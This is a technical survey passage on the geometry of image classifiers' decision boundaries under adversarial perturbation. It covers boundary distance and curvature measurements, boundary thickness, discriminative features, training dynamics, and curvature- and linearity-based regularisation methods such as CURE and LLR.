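A boundary could be close along 50 axes but far away in the directions between them. To check this, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions within the subspace spanned by an image's first m perturbations and found the boundary along each by binary search. The average distance and the spread both increased smoothly as m grew. They also divided the distance to the farthest crossing in each subspace by the length of the longest perturbation spanning it. This ratio was usually low, and lower for the adversarially trained network, though for some images the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them.

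They counted a crossing only if the image there was still valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. In the worst case, this left 40% of the random directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The smooth growth therefore describes only the directions with a valid crossing. The boundary may be far away in many of the others, since half of all random directions lead away from a flat boundary and never reach it.

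In an appendix check on a single image, the distance to the boundary averaged 0.093 along 100 random directions in the image's 50-dimensional subspace. Ten repetitions with new random directions gave averages with a standard deviation of 0.0007. If the draws were independent, the individual distances had a standard deviation of only about 7% of their mean. Distances to a flat boundary would vary many times over, because they depend on how directly each direction points towards it. At least for this image, the boundary seems to curve around it at a nearly constant distance within the subspace.

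### Isolated pockets and sharp protrusions

Paiton and colleagues consider their results incompatible with two older explanations. One is Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in rare, isolated pockets. If so, an attack might find a pocket in one direction, but nearby directions would miss it. Paiton and colleagues instead found that many perpendicular directions, and most of the valid directions sampled between them, cross the decision boundary at similar distances.

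This is good evidence about the near side of the boundary, but a search that stops at the first crossing does not measure how far the wrong class extends beyond it. In earlier experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues moved MNIST digits along the gradient sign and found that the wrong answer persisted over a long, unbroken stretch. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy "broad subspaces", since a perturbation only has to be long enough and point partly along the gradient.

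Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, added random noise to 125 adversarial images per network, with 100 draws at each noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move the images out of the wrong class completely. The unaltered images withstood even more noise. If the adversarial images lay in pockets no wider than the perturbation, noise of the same length would almost always have moved them out. Such noise is less likely to move an image back across a flat boundary it has just crossed, because only a tiny component of the noise points in that direction. The regions of adversarial examples therefore extend widely in most directions, even if the image that an attack returns is close to their edge.

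Paiton and colleagues also reject the idea that the boundary has sharp protrusions, which they attribute to Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019). In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues argued that a natural image has a boundary close by, but that very few directions lead to it within a short distance. The measurements rule out a single narrow spike, but they do not contradict the claim that few directions lead to the boundary. A random direction in CIFAR-10's space has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so random noise can miss a boundary that is close throughout that subspace.

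The same arithmetic may partly explain why Sutton and colleagues found that noise ten times as long as an attack changed labels more often than a flat boundary would allow. About 1.3 attack lengths of such noise would fall within a 50-dimensional subspace, which might occasionally be enough to change the label if the boundary wraps around the image within that subspace. Their networks had only two classes, so the extra label changes cannot come from a second wrong class.

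Yu and colleagues built a detector based on their account of where natural images lie. It rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to move the image into another class. An ordinary adversarial example fails the first test because it is so close to the boundary. An attacker who knows this can push the image deeper into the wrong class, but then it is too far from the other classes and fails the second test. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, natural images needed very few steps to reach a randomly chosen class, while images attacked for 400 steps to make them withstand noise needed many more. The detector caught 49% of the strongest attacks while wrongly rejecting 20% of natural images. This is weak protection, but the results suggest that natural images lie close to the boundaries of many classes, as the perpendicular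 perturbations also indicate.

### Earlier counts of adversarial directions

Counting perpendicular adversarial directions goes back to Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They did not begin with the shortest perturbation. Their method computes the gradient at an image and constructs k perpendicular vectors that all lean towards it at the same angle. Each has a share 1/√k of its length along the gradient. If a perturbation of length ε is to cross a flat boundary at distance d, that share must be at least d/ε, so the largest possible number of directions is

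$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\varepsilon^2}{d^2} \right\rfloor,$$

up to the ambient dimension. This is the inequality above with all the distances equal.

They applied the method to MNIST with perturbations of length up to 5, and counted how many directions also fooled a second network.

| Networks | Directions that fool the first network | Directions that also fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 |
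| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 |

The most vulnerable digits had more than 200 adversarial directions. Random perturbations of length 5 within the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89%.

The figure of about 25 shared dimensions is now mainly of historical interest. It depends as much on the perturbation length allowed as on the boundary, since doubling ε in the formula quadruples the count. Even a flat boundary 0.75 away is enough to give 44 directions, so the method provides no evidence that the boundary bends. The successive searches of Paiton and colleagues, by contrast, would find only one direction if there were a single flat boundary and the first search were exact. Neither count is comparable with the thousands of dimensions that Salvatore and colleagues estimated for perceptual manifolds, which describe how high-confidence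 images spread out.

The same caution applies to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which introduced training on perturbations generated on other networks and reports that this reduces the dimension of the space of adversarial examples. Doubling the distance to a flat boundary would cut the measured dimension to a quarter without changing the boundary's shape.

Paiton and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues make the vectors perpendicular and then clip the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of vectors remained exactly perpendicular. They found the same problem in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018), which measured distances along a random set of 784 directions. Vectors can span a large subspace without being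 exactly perpendicular, so the objection makes the counts unreliable but doesn't show that the true number is small.

Another result in the 2017 paper seems to conflict with the later measurements. Tramèr and colleagues approximated the loss by its gradient and second derivatives at the image, using smooth neurons, and the best perturbation they found perpendicular to the gradient was not adversarial. But second derivatives at the image describe how the loss curves there, and a boundary several units away may curve quite differently. Paiton and colleagues' search re-evaluates the network as it moves, so it can follow curves that a single approximation misses.

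Restricting an attack to random dimensions gives the results expected of a flat boundary. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that the success of PGD within k of n dimensions depends on the single quantity

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1,$$

where p specifies how the attack measures length. For Euclidean length p and q are both 2, which gives the √(n/k) rule again. For a limit on each pixel q is 1, so an attacker with a quarter of the pixels needs four times the limit instead of twice. The same formula follows from a simple linear model. A boundary can therefore look flat to an attack in random dimensions and still be close in dozens of well-chosen directions.

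### The shape operator

To measure the boundary's curvature, let F again be the rival class's lead over the image's own class, and let N = ∇F/‖∇F‖ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. N turns as a point moves along a curved boundary, and the shape operator gives the rate of turning for each direction of movement. On a sphere of radius R, a short step of length t in any direction turns N by t/R radians, so the principal curvatures are all 1/R.

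Differentiating N along a direction v gives

$$\frac{H v}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert} + (\text{a multiple of } \nabla F),$$

where H is again the matrix of F's second derivatives, called the Hessian. The last term is perpendicular to the boundary, so it disappears when we keep only the part along the boundary. If the columns of the matrix T are n − 1 perpendicular unit vectors along the boundary, the shape operator is therefore

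$$S = \frac{T^{\mathsf T} H\, T}{\lVert\nabla F\rVert}.$$

The eigenvalues of the boundary's curvature matrix are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are their directions. The mean curvature is the average of the eigenvalues. For the same Hessian, a steeper score difference F makes the boundary flatter, because F changes so fast across the boundary that small second-order changes in F hardly move the boundary.

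Paiton and colleagues derive the same operator differently. Near a boundary point, they describe the boundary as the graph of a function g, which gives one coordinate in terms of the other n − 1. They then compute the curvatures from the first and second derivatives of g. To restrict the operator S to a subspace, they compute PSPᵀ, where the rows of P span the subspace.

### The correction to earlier formulas

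Earlier researchers had worked with all n dimensions and used a projection matrix to remove the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), the conference version of their paper on classification regions, gives the principal curvatures as the non-zero eigenvalues of PHP/‖∇F‖, where P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ. This P removes the perpendicular direction only if the gradient has length 1. If the gradient has length 20, P multiplies vectors in that direction by −399 instead of 0.

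Paiton and colleagues tested the formulas on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, every curvature should be 1. Their method was correct to about 16 decimal places. The formula with the unscaled gradient had an average error of about 150. The version Poole and colleagues used in 2016, which scales the gradient properly, had an average error of 0.1.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that projecting the Hessian cannot give correct curvatures, but the error they report seems to come only from an extra zero for the perpendicular direction. Nine correct curvatures and one such zero would give exactly their average error of 0.1 over ten values, and the same holds at every radius and dimension they tried. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, an extra zero would change the mean curvature by 0.03%, and taking only non-zero eigenvalues removes it.

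The unscaled version also gets nine of the ten values right on the sphere, with all the error in the tenth. The error could be worse in a network, because the Hessian mixes the perpendicular direction with the others. But Fawzi and colleagues describe P as the projection onto the boundary's tangent space, so the missing scaling may be only a slip in the text. Their formula for curvature in a single direction along the boundary is correct either way. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier measurements may have been right for the cases studied.

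### How the boundary curves near images

Curvature requires second derivatives, and in a ReLU network these are zero wherever they exist. The network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where they meet. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained versions of ResNet-50 with ELU neurons, which replace the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve. They measured the boundary's curvature for 50 images, with ten adversarial directions each. Switching to ELU hardly changed accuracy, with or without attacks, but the measured curvatures still come from different networks than the ones people usually deploy.

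All the boundary points had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Near images, the ordinary network's mean curvature tended to be negative, consistent with the asymmetry Fawzi and colleagues reported. Boundary points between two test images had smaller mean curvatures than points reached by an attack.

The boundary was much more curved within the subspace of adversarial directions than within random subspaces. Some contrast is expected whenever the boundary bends in only a few directions. If 50 of the 3,071 principal curvatures were c and the rest were zero, a random direction along the boundary would have an average curvature of only 0.016c. Measuring curvature in random subspaces is therefore a poor way to tell whether a boundary has strongly curved directions. The result for adversarial subspaces is more informative because it shows that the directions in which the boundary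 is close overlap with those in which it bends.

The mean curvature is also negative within the adversarial subspaces of the ordinary network, for reasons that are less obvious. If the boundary were close in many directions because it curved around the image, the curvature there should be mostly positive. Instead, the regions of several wrong classes may each bulge towards the image. A person standing among a few large round columns similarly has a surface close by on several sides, although every column curves away. The sharp turns in the boundary would then lie at the junctions between the regions, which a measurement for one pair of classes does not include.

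That explanation fits the variety of wrong classes near each image, but not the single image whose boundary was almost equally far away in all the valid directions sampled, because a handful of bulging regions would leave wide gaps in 50 dimensions. Measuring distance and curvature on the same networks and in the same subspaces, with up to 50 directions, would help settle the question.

Adversarial training flattened the boundary more near adversarial examples than between test images, and the flattening was clearer in adversarial subspaces than in random ones. Part of this flattening may simply reflect the boundary being farther away. Enlarging any shape five times divides its curvatures by five, and adversarial training increased the typical distance to the boundary at least fivefold. Showing that the boundary also changed shape would require comparing curvature multiplied by distance with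 and without adversarial training.

The training method affected curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did, but the evidence is narrow. For the WideResNet, Paiton and colleagues measured only ten images and eight directions per image because the measurements take a lot of computation, and they trained each CIFAR-10 network only once. On MNIST, where they trained five networks of each kind, the distances varied less between training runs than between images. Curvatures were lower overall on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, but the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved within its adversarial subspaces.

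Every crossing the greedy search finds is real, so a better search could only find shorter distances to the boundary, and the boundary would still be near in many directions. But a better search might shorten the first perturbation more than the later ones, which would make the distance grow faster from direction to direction. It would also choose different directions, and the curvature within the adversarial subspace depends on which directions are chosen.

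## Boundary thickness and the features a boundary follows

Distance and curvature describe where a decision boundary runs, but not how abruptly a network's confidence changes near it. In *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) call a boundary thin if confidence changes over a short distance, and argue that thin boundaries make networks less robust. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) concluded that training puts the boundary close to the data in the directions that help to separate the classes. This conflicts with the view that the boundary is close where the data leave it unconstrained.

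### Thickness and distance

Suppose a network assigns an input x_r to class i and an input x_s to class j. Let g(x) be the probability it gives class i minus the probability it gives class j. Boundary thickness is the length of the part of the straight path between the two inputs on which g stays between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many pairs:

$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_r-x_s\rVert\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha<g(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\right].$$

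Here x(t) moves along the path as t goes from 0 to 1, and the indicator **1** equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, x_r is a training image, x_s is the same image after an attack towards a random class, α is 0 and β is 0.75. The thickness is then the distance over which the original class's lead falls from 0.75 to zero.

A classifier with a single input x shows how thickness differs from distance. Let the probability of class i be 1/(1 + e^(−w(x − b))), so that the boundary is at x = b and w sets the steepness. The lead is 0.75 when the probability is 0.875, which happens at w(x − b) = ln 7, or about 1.95. The thickness is therefore 1.95/w, wherever the boundary is. For an image at x = 1:

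| Steepness w | Boundary at b | Boundary distance | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The first two classifiers agree on the label of every input, so an attacker needs the same perturbation against both, although one boundary is ten times thinner. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten also thins the boundary without changing any label. A thin boundary can therefore be far from an image. When α = 0, however, a thick boundary cannot be very close to the image along the measured path, because the part of the path counted as thickness lies between the image and the crossing.

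Measured thickness also depends on the length of the attack, which Yang and colleagues limited to 1.0. If a network is so robust that the original class's lead stays above 0.75 over that distance, the measured thickness is zero.

For linear classifiers, thickness limits how far the boundary can tilt. Suppose the two classes sit at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the classifier must score each at least 1 in favour of its correct class. A weight vector of length u, tilted by an angle t, gives a score of u cos t, so cos t must be at least 1/u. With u = 2, the thickness is 0.97 and the tilt can be at most 60°. With u = 20, the thickness is 0.10 and the tilt can reach 87°, though a boundary this thin need not tilt at all. Yang and colleagues prove the general version, in which the largest possible tilt never increases as the boundary gets thicker.

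### Thickness, robustness and overfitting

Yang and colleagues measured boundary thickness in several CIFAR-10 networks that had no adversarial training. Boundaries were thinnest without weight decay, thicker with it, and thickest with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, mixed in the same proportions. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, rose in the same order. Boundaries also became thinner whenever the training schedule reduced the step size.

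Mixup thickens the boundary along the lines between images. If a network fitted the blended labels perfectly, its probability for "cat" minus its probability for "dog" would fall evenly from 1 to −1 along the line from a cat image to a dog image. The drop from 0.75 to 0 would take up three-eighths of that line. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically almost 20 apart, so the thickness along the line would be about 7. But the boundary can still be 0.3 away from an image in a direction that the blends don't cover, and mixup alone gave hardly any robustness to attacks.

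Yang and colleagues therefore designed noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure noise and assigns the noise to an extra class, "none". The attacks in the table could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Corrupted images | Attack made on another network | PGD on the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% |
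| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 1.5% |

Noisy mixup made the boundary thicker and helped most against adversarial examples crafted on another network. It had little effect on direct attacks, which means most images still had a boundary nearby.

Thickness was more informative among adversarially trained networks. These networks often overfit, with much higher robust accuracy on training images than on test images. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, training length and the use of cutout, which masks part of each image. Settings that thickened the boundary raised robust test accuracy and narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy. The average distance to the boundary along the attack direction did not distinguish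 more robust networks from less robust ones.

A much larger comparison limits this result. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks and measured how boundary thickness correlated with the same gap. The rank correlation was −0.02, so in a pair of networks, the one with the thicker boundary had the smaller gap about half the time. The correlation was strong among networks with standard adversarial training, the only kind that Yang and colleagues had used for this comparison, but not across different training methods. Part of the reason may be that the gap is a poor measure of robustness when ordinary networks are included, since a network with 0% robust accuracy on both training and test images has no gap.

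A newer measure, from Burfitt and colleagues, is the boundary's surface volume, estimated from the share of sampled points that lie within a small distance of it. In convolutional networks, a smaller boundary was associated with better accuracy on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10. The relationship was less stable in fully connected networks. These results concern accuracy on new images, which often does not predict robustness.

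### A boundary that follows useful directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues began with artificial data in 100 dimensions. The two classes were 5 apart along one direction, and in the other 99 both had random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The formula in the paper puts the classes 10 apart, but the measured distances fit 5. They trained a network with ten hidden layers, which classified every test point correctly, and used DeepFool to measure the distance to the boundary within chosen sets of directions.

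The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when the attack could use only the other 99 directions. A flat boundary tilted by about 11° would give the same two distances, so the network's decision depended only slightly on the noise.

"Hold Me Tight! Influence of Discriminative Features on Deep Network Boundaries" measured how far real images lie from the decision boundary along different frequencies. It used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far away along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. When new networks were trained on images with the low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern of distances on MNIST and ImageNet largely swapped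 too, which suggests that it comes mainly from the data and not from the network's design.

Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so swapping frequencies also swaps how much the images vary along each direction. The result alone therefore cannot show whether the boundary follows the features that are useful for classification or those that vary most. Another artificial dataset separates these two explanations better. Its classes differ by a small amount ε along one direction and alternate in widely spaced groups along another, where a boundary could stay a distance of 5 from every point. When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating groups. When ε was above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the first direction, even though the data varied less along that direction than along those containing only noise.

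That switch put the boundary about ten times closer than necessary. Test accuracy was also 100% at small ε, which is evidence against overfitting. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that training favours boundaries that keep each class in one connected region, if possible with straight paths between its members, and so favours a single cut over an alternating pattern.

The example also suggests how adversarial training can move a boundary so far with small perturbations. An attack that can move points by more than ε along the first direction makes that direction useless, so the network has to use the alternating groups, and the boundary distance increases from about 0.5 to 5. In real networks, adversarial training increased the distance most along high frequencies, although the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 were mostly low-frequency. Replacing 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial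 copies and training a little longer moved the boundary far from those images in the attacked directions, but changed it much less around the other images.

### Useful or unconstrained directions

The artificial noise varied in all 99 useless directions, so training penalised any boundary that depended on it. The noise therefore does not test the unconstrained view, which concerns directions in which the data do not vary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested that view by removing every frequency outside the lowest quarter from CIFAR-10 images, which left 768 of the 3,072 dimensions. If training leaves the boundary unconstrained in the other 2,304, it should be close to the images in those directions.

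The network trained on filtered images became almost insensitive to the frequencies the filter had removed. For 95% of test images, a perturbation in the highest frequency band needed a length of at least 5 to change the network's prediction. Its accuracy on complete images was only about 3 percentage points lower than that of a network trained on them. The network trained on complete images classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly, so it had relied on the fine detail.

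The ordinary network lost its sensitivity to high frequencies after a few more epochs of training on filtered images. This result is even harder to reconcile with the frozen-weights explanation, because weights that receive no gradient should have kept that sensitivity. However, the network was convolutional, and the frozen-weights argument is hard to apply to such networks.

Neither view accounts for all the evidence:

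| Observation | Useful directions | Unconstrained directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing high frequencies moves the boundary away along them | explained | not explained |
| A new network learns real classes from perturbed images with wrong labels | explained | not explained |
| Grey borders around digits make networks more vulnerable | not explained | explained |
| Some perturbations fool one network and teach a new one nothing | not explained | explained |
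| Smaller starting weights lengthen off-subspace perturbations | not explained | explained |

The results for grey borders and missing frequencies look contradictory, since in both cases some input dimensions carry no information. If the networks are convolutional, the results may differ because each filter is applied across the whole image. A filter that detects pen strokes in the digit will also respond to strokes in the border, but it need not respond to a fine texture that it was never trained to detect.

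### How the distance changes during training

If the boundary follows useful directions, it may move closer to the data as the network learns to use more of them. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool after every epoch to measure how far 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images were from the boundary. Their published curves cover MNIST and clothing images.

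The boundary was very close to the images before training, as the calculation for untrained ReLU networks predicts. It jumped away during the first epoch, then moved closer again and never returned to its peak distance. It was no closer to test images than to training images, and it kept getting closer after accuracy had almost stopped improving. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 curve shows a similar fall in distance, but it starts after the first epoch and so misses the jump.

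Mickisch and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains the fall in distance to the boundary, because test error was still decreasing at the same time. They also doubt that the networks were too small to keep the boundary away, because the same architectures kept it away under adversarial training. When PGD examples made up half of each batch, the distance fell only slightly on clothing images and rose slightly on MNIST.

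The distances fell partly because the loss pulls the boundary towards misclassified images, which were closer to it than correctly classified ones. Once the boundary passes an image, that image counts as correct but is still very close to the boundary. The process resembles the hammer blows in the dimpled manifold model. It cannot explain the whole fall, because the distances of correctly classified images fell more generally.

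*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports a partly similar result for graph data. Networks trained for more epochs on two citation datasets became more vulnerable, as the paper's theoretical bound suggests. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments on images, very long training seemed to have the opposite effect.

Adversarial training does not move the boundary away from every image at once. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived the speed at which the boundary moves away from an image during an update. If F is the correct class's lead, then at the nearest boundary point

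$$\text{speed} = \frac{1}{\lVert\nabla_x F\rVert}\,\frac{dF}{dt}.$$

The update raises F at the old boundary point, so the boundary moves outwards to where F is zero again. It moves less far where F is steep. In one step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the boundary moved closer to 29% of the images that were still within the attacker's reach, even though the step trained on those images. The figure was the same whether the network had started with ordinary or adversarial training.

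### Whether networks share a boundary

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the boundaries of separately trained networks. They drew a plane through three random CIFAR-10 images, classified 2,500 points on it, and counted how often two networks agreed. Two runs of ResNet-18 from different starting weights agreed on 84% of points. The figure was 75% for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and 67% for MLP-Mixer, another patch-based design. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, and wider ones were more consistent.

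Mixup changed these regions little. ResNet-18 networks trained with and without it agreed on 77% of points. For vision transformers the agreement was 81%, which was higher than the agreement between two ordinary runs of the transformer. So mixup can thicken a boundary without moving it much, at least at this scale.

The scale is too coarse to show adversarial examples. When the images are almost 20 apart, neighbouring points on the plane are about 0.5 apart, which is larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. The plane also contains hardly any of the directions in which the boundary is closest. Two networks can therefore classify nearly the whole plane the same way and still have different adversarial perturbations.

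For an attack on one network to transfer to a second, the second network's boundary must be close in the direction of the attack. If the second boundary is flat and the angle between the shortest directions to the two boundaries has a cosine of 0.2, the perturbation must be five times as long as the shortest one that reaches the second boundary.

Recent measurements suggest that ordinary networks of different designs share little at this scale. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that small PGD perturbations made for an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three newer designs only 2.8% of the time on average. Raising the limit on pixel changes fourfold increased this to 6.2%. Earlier experiments found much more transfer, but their networks were more alike. Perturbations also transferred poorly between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so a shared design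 does not guarantee transfer.

Adversarially trained networks of different designs were sensitive to overlapping sets of pixels, mostly on the objects in the image, whereas the sensitive pixels of ordinary networks looked like unrelated noise. This fits Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' account, because adversarial training removes many of the features a network could use, so different networks have to rely on the same remaining ones.

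Training a network to imitate another brings their decision boundaries closer together, but not everywhere. Somepalli and colleagues found that imitating networks usually agreed with the network they copied more than independently trained networks did. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), an imitating network matched its teachers' boundaries near the input where an attack starts, but not farther away. Single-step attacks made on the imitating network transferred better than multi-step attacks, probably because single-step attacks depend only on the gradient at that input.

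## Whether flattening the loss or the boundary makes networks robust

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from images and also flattens it, so researchers cannot tell from measurements of the trained networks whether the flattening contributes to robustness. Several groups have therefore reduced curvature directly and then attacked the networks. If curvature makes networks vulnerable, reducing it should make them more robust even without adversarial training. However, the main experiments flatten the loss instead of the boundary, and the loss can curve strongly where the boundary is flat.

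### Gradient size, loss curvature and boundary curvature

For two classes, let F be the correct class's lead over the other and p the probability that the network gives the correct class. The usual loss is L = log(1 + e^(−F)). Its gradient and its matrix of second derivatives are

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla F, \qquad H_L = p(1-p)\,\nabla F\,\nabla F^{\mathsf T} - (1-p)\,H_F.$$

The matrix H_F describes how the lead curves, and this curvature also curves the boundary. The other term of H_L depends on how steep the lead is. It remains even if the lead falls linearly, because the loss is a curved function of the lead.

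Suppose an image has a lead of 3, which falls at a constant rate of 10 towards the boundary. The boundary is flat and 0.3 away, but the loss has a curvature of 4.5 at the image. Halving all the network's scores leaves the boundary in place, but it lowers the curvature to 3.7 and lengthens the loss gradient from 0.47 to 0.91.

A flat boundary can still pass extremely close to the data, as it does in Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifiers.

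### How curvature shortens an attack

Near an image, a quadratic function approximates the loss better than a straight line does:

$$L(x+r) \approx L(x) + \nabla L\cdot r + \tfrac12\, r^{\mathsf T} H_L\, r.$$

Let g be the length of the gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of H_L, assumed positive. A step of length t can raise this approximate loss by at most gt + νt²/2. If the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, setting this expression equal to c and solving for t gives

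$$t = \frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right) = \frac{2c}{g+\sqrt{g^2+2\nu c}}.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved that no shorter perturbation can change the label if the quadratic approximation holds. The formula is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. For c = 1, it gives these distances:

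| Largest curvature ν | Gradient length 1 | Gradient length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Curvature matters most when the gradient is small. At ν = 10, reducing the gradient to a tenth of its size increases the perturbation an attack needs by only about a fifth, whereas a straight-line estimate predicts a tenfold increase. A small gradient at the image can therefore make a network look far more robust than it is.

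For ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. With g = c = 1 and ν = 10, a cosine of 0.43 bounds the length of the shortest attack between 0.36 and 0.41, so the bounds are quite tight. After adversarial training, the cosine rose to 0.90. One would expect this if the scores had become nearly linear, because the remaining curvature would then lie along the gradient.

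The quadratic approximation can still be inaccurate. For the image with a lead of 3, the loss rises by 0.64 between the image and the boundary. The true distance to the boundary is 0.3, but the quadratic approximation gives 0.44 and the straight-line estimate from the loss gives 1.36.

### Penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a trained ResNet-18 and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. The eigenvalues of H_L, averaged over 100 test images, became much smaller. A single gradient step also became nearly as effective an attack as 20 steps of PGD, because one step finds almost the worst perturbation when the loss is nearly linear. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38% under the single-step attack and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

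To test whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, they developed curvature regularisation, or CURE. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lVert \nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient, and h is a fixed step size. For a small h, the penalty is approximately h²‖H_L z‖², so it measures curvature in one direction without requiring the whole Hessian H_L. That direction is a good choice because only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point towards the most curved direction. A step of finite length also detects the bends in a ReLU network, which its second derivatives do not capture.

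They applied CURE to trained networks for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, the results were:

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

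CURE produced most of the robustness of adversarial training, although it never penalised wrong answers on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that adversarial training works by reducing curvature. But the penalty also depends on the size of the gradients. Halving every gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter, even though the gradients still change just as much in proportion to their length. A network can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking its gradients, which would make it more robust even if its boundary kept the same shape.

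### Local linearity regularisation

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised departures from a straight line over the attacker's whole range. For perturbations δ that change no pixel value by more than ε, they define the linearity error as

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\right|.$$

The change in the loss is the straight-line prediction plus the error of that prediction, so it follows that

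$$\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)\right| \le \left|\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\right| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

Their training method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both terms on the right. It still needs an inner search, but for the point where the straight-line approximation is worst instead of the point where the loss is highest.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a large network trained with LLR kept 52.8% accuracy under the strongest attack Qin and colleagues tried, compared with 49.8% for the same network with adversarial training and 45.5% with CURE. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% and adversarial training 39.7%. LLR used two search steps instead of 30, which cut training time from 36 hours to 7. At 16/255, though, neither method exceeded 7%, and LLR lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 51%.

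Qin and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on γ alone. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.4%, compared with 51.1% when they penalised both terms on the same network. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where penalising γ alone gave 41.3% and penalising both terms gave 47.0%.

Penalising γ alone does not isolate curvature, however. An appendix to the paper proves that for the usual loss

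$$\left|\delta\cdot\nabla L(x)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\bigl(\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+e\bigr)},$$

where e is the error of a particular quadratic approximation. If γ is 0.1, p is 0.8 and e is negligible, the straight-line prediction cannot exceed 0.5. The example with the flat boundary shows why the two quantities are linked: when the lead is already straight, the linearity error of the loss comes entirely from the lead's steepness. Reducing the error can therefore reduce the gradient term, so the success of LLR doesn't show which of them matters more.

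### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

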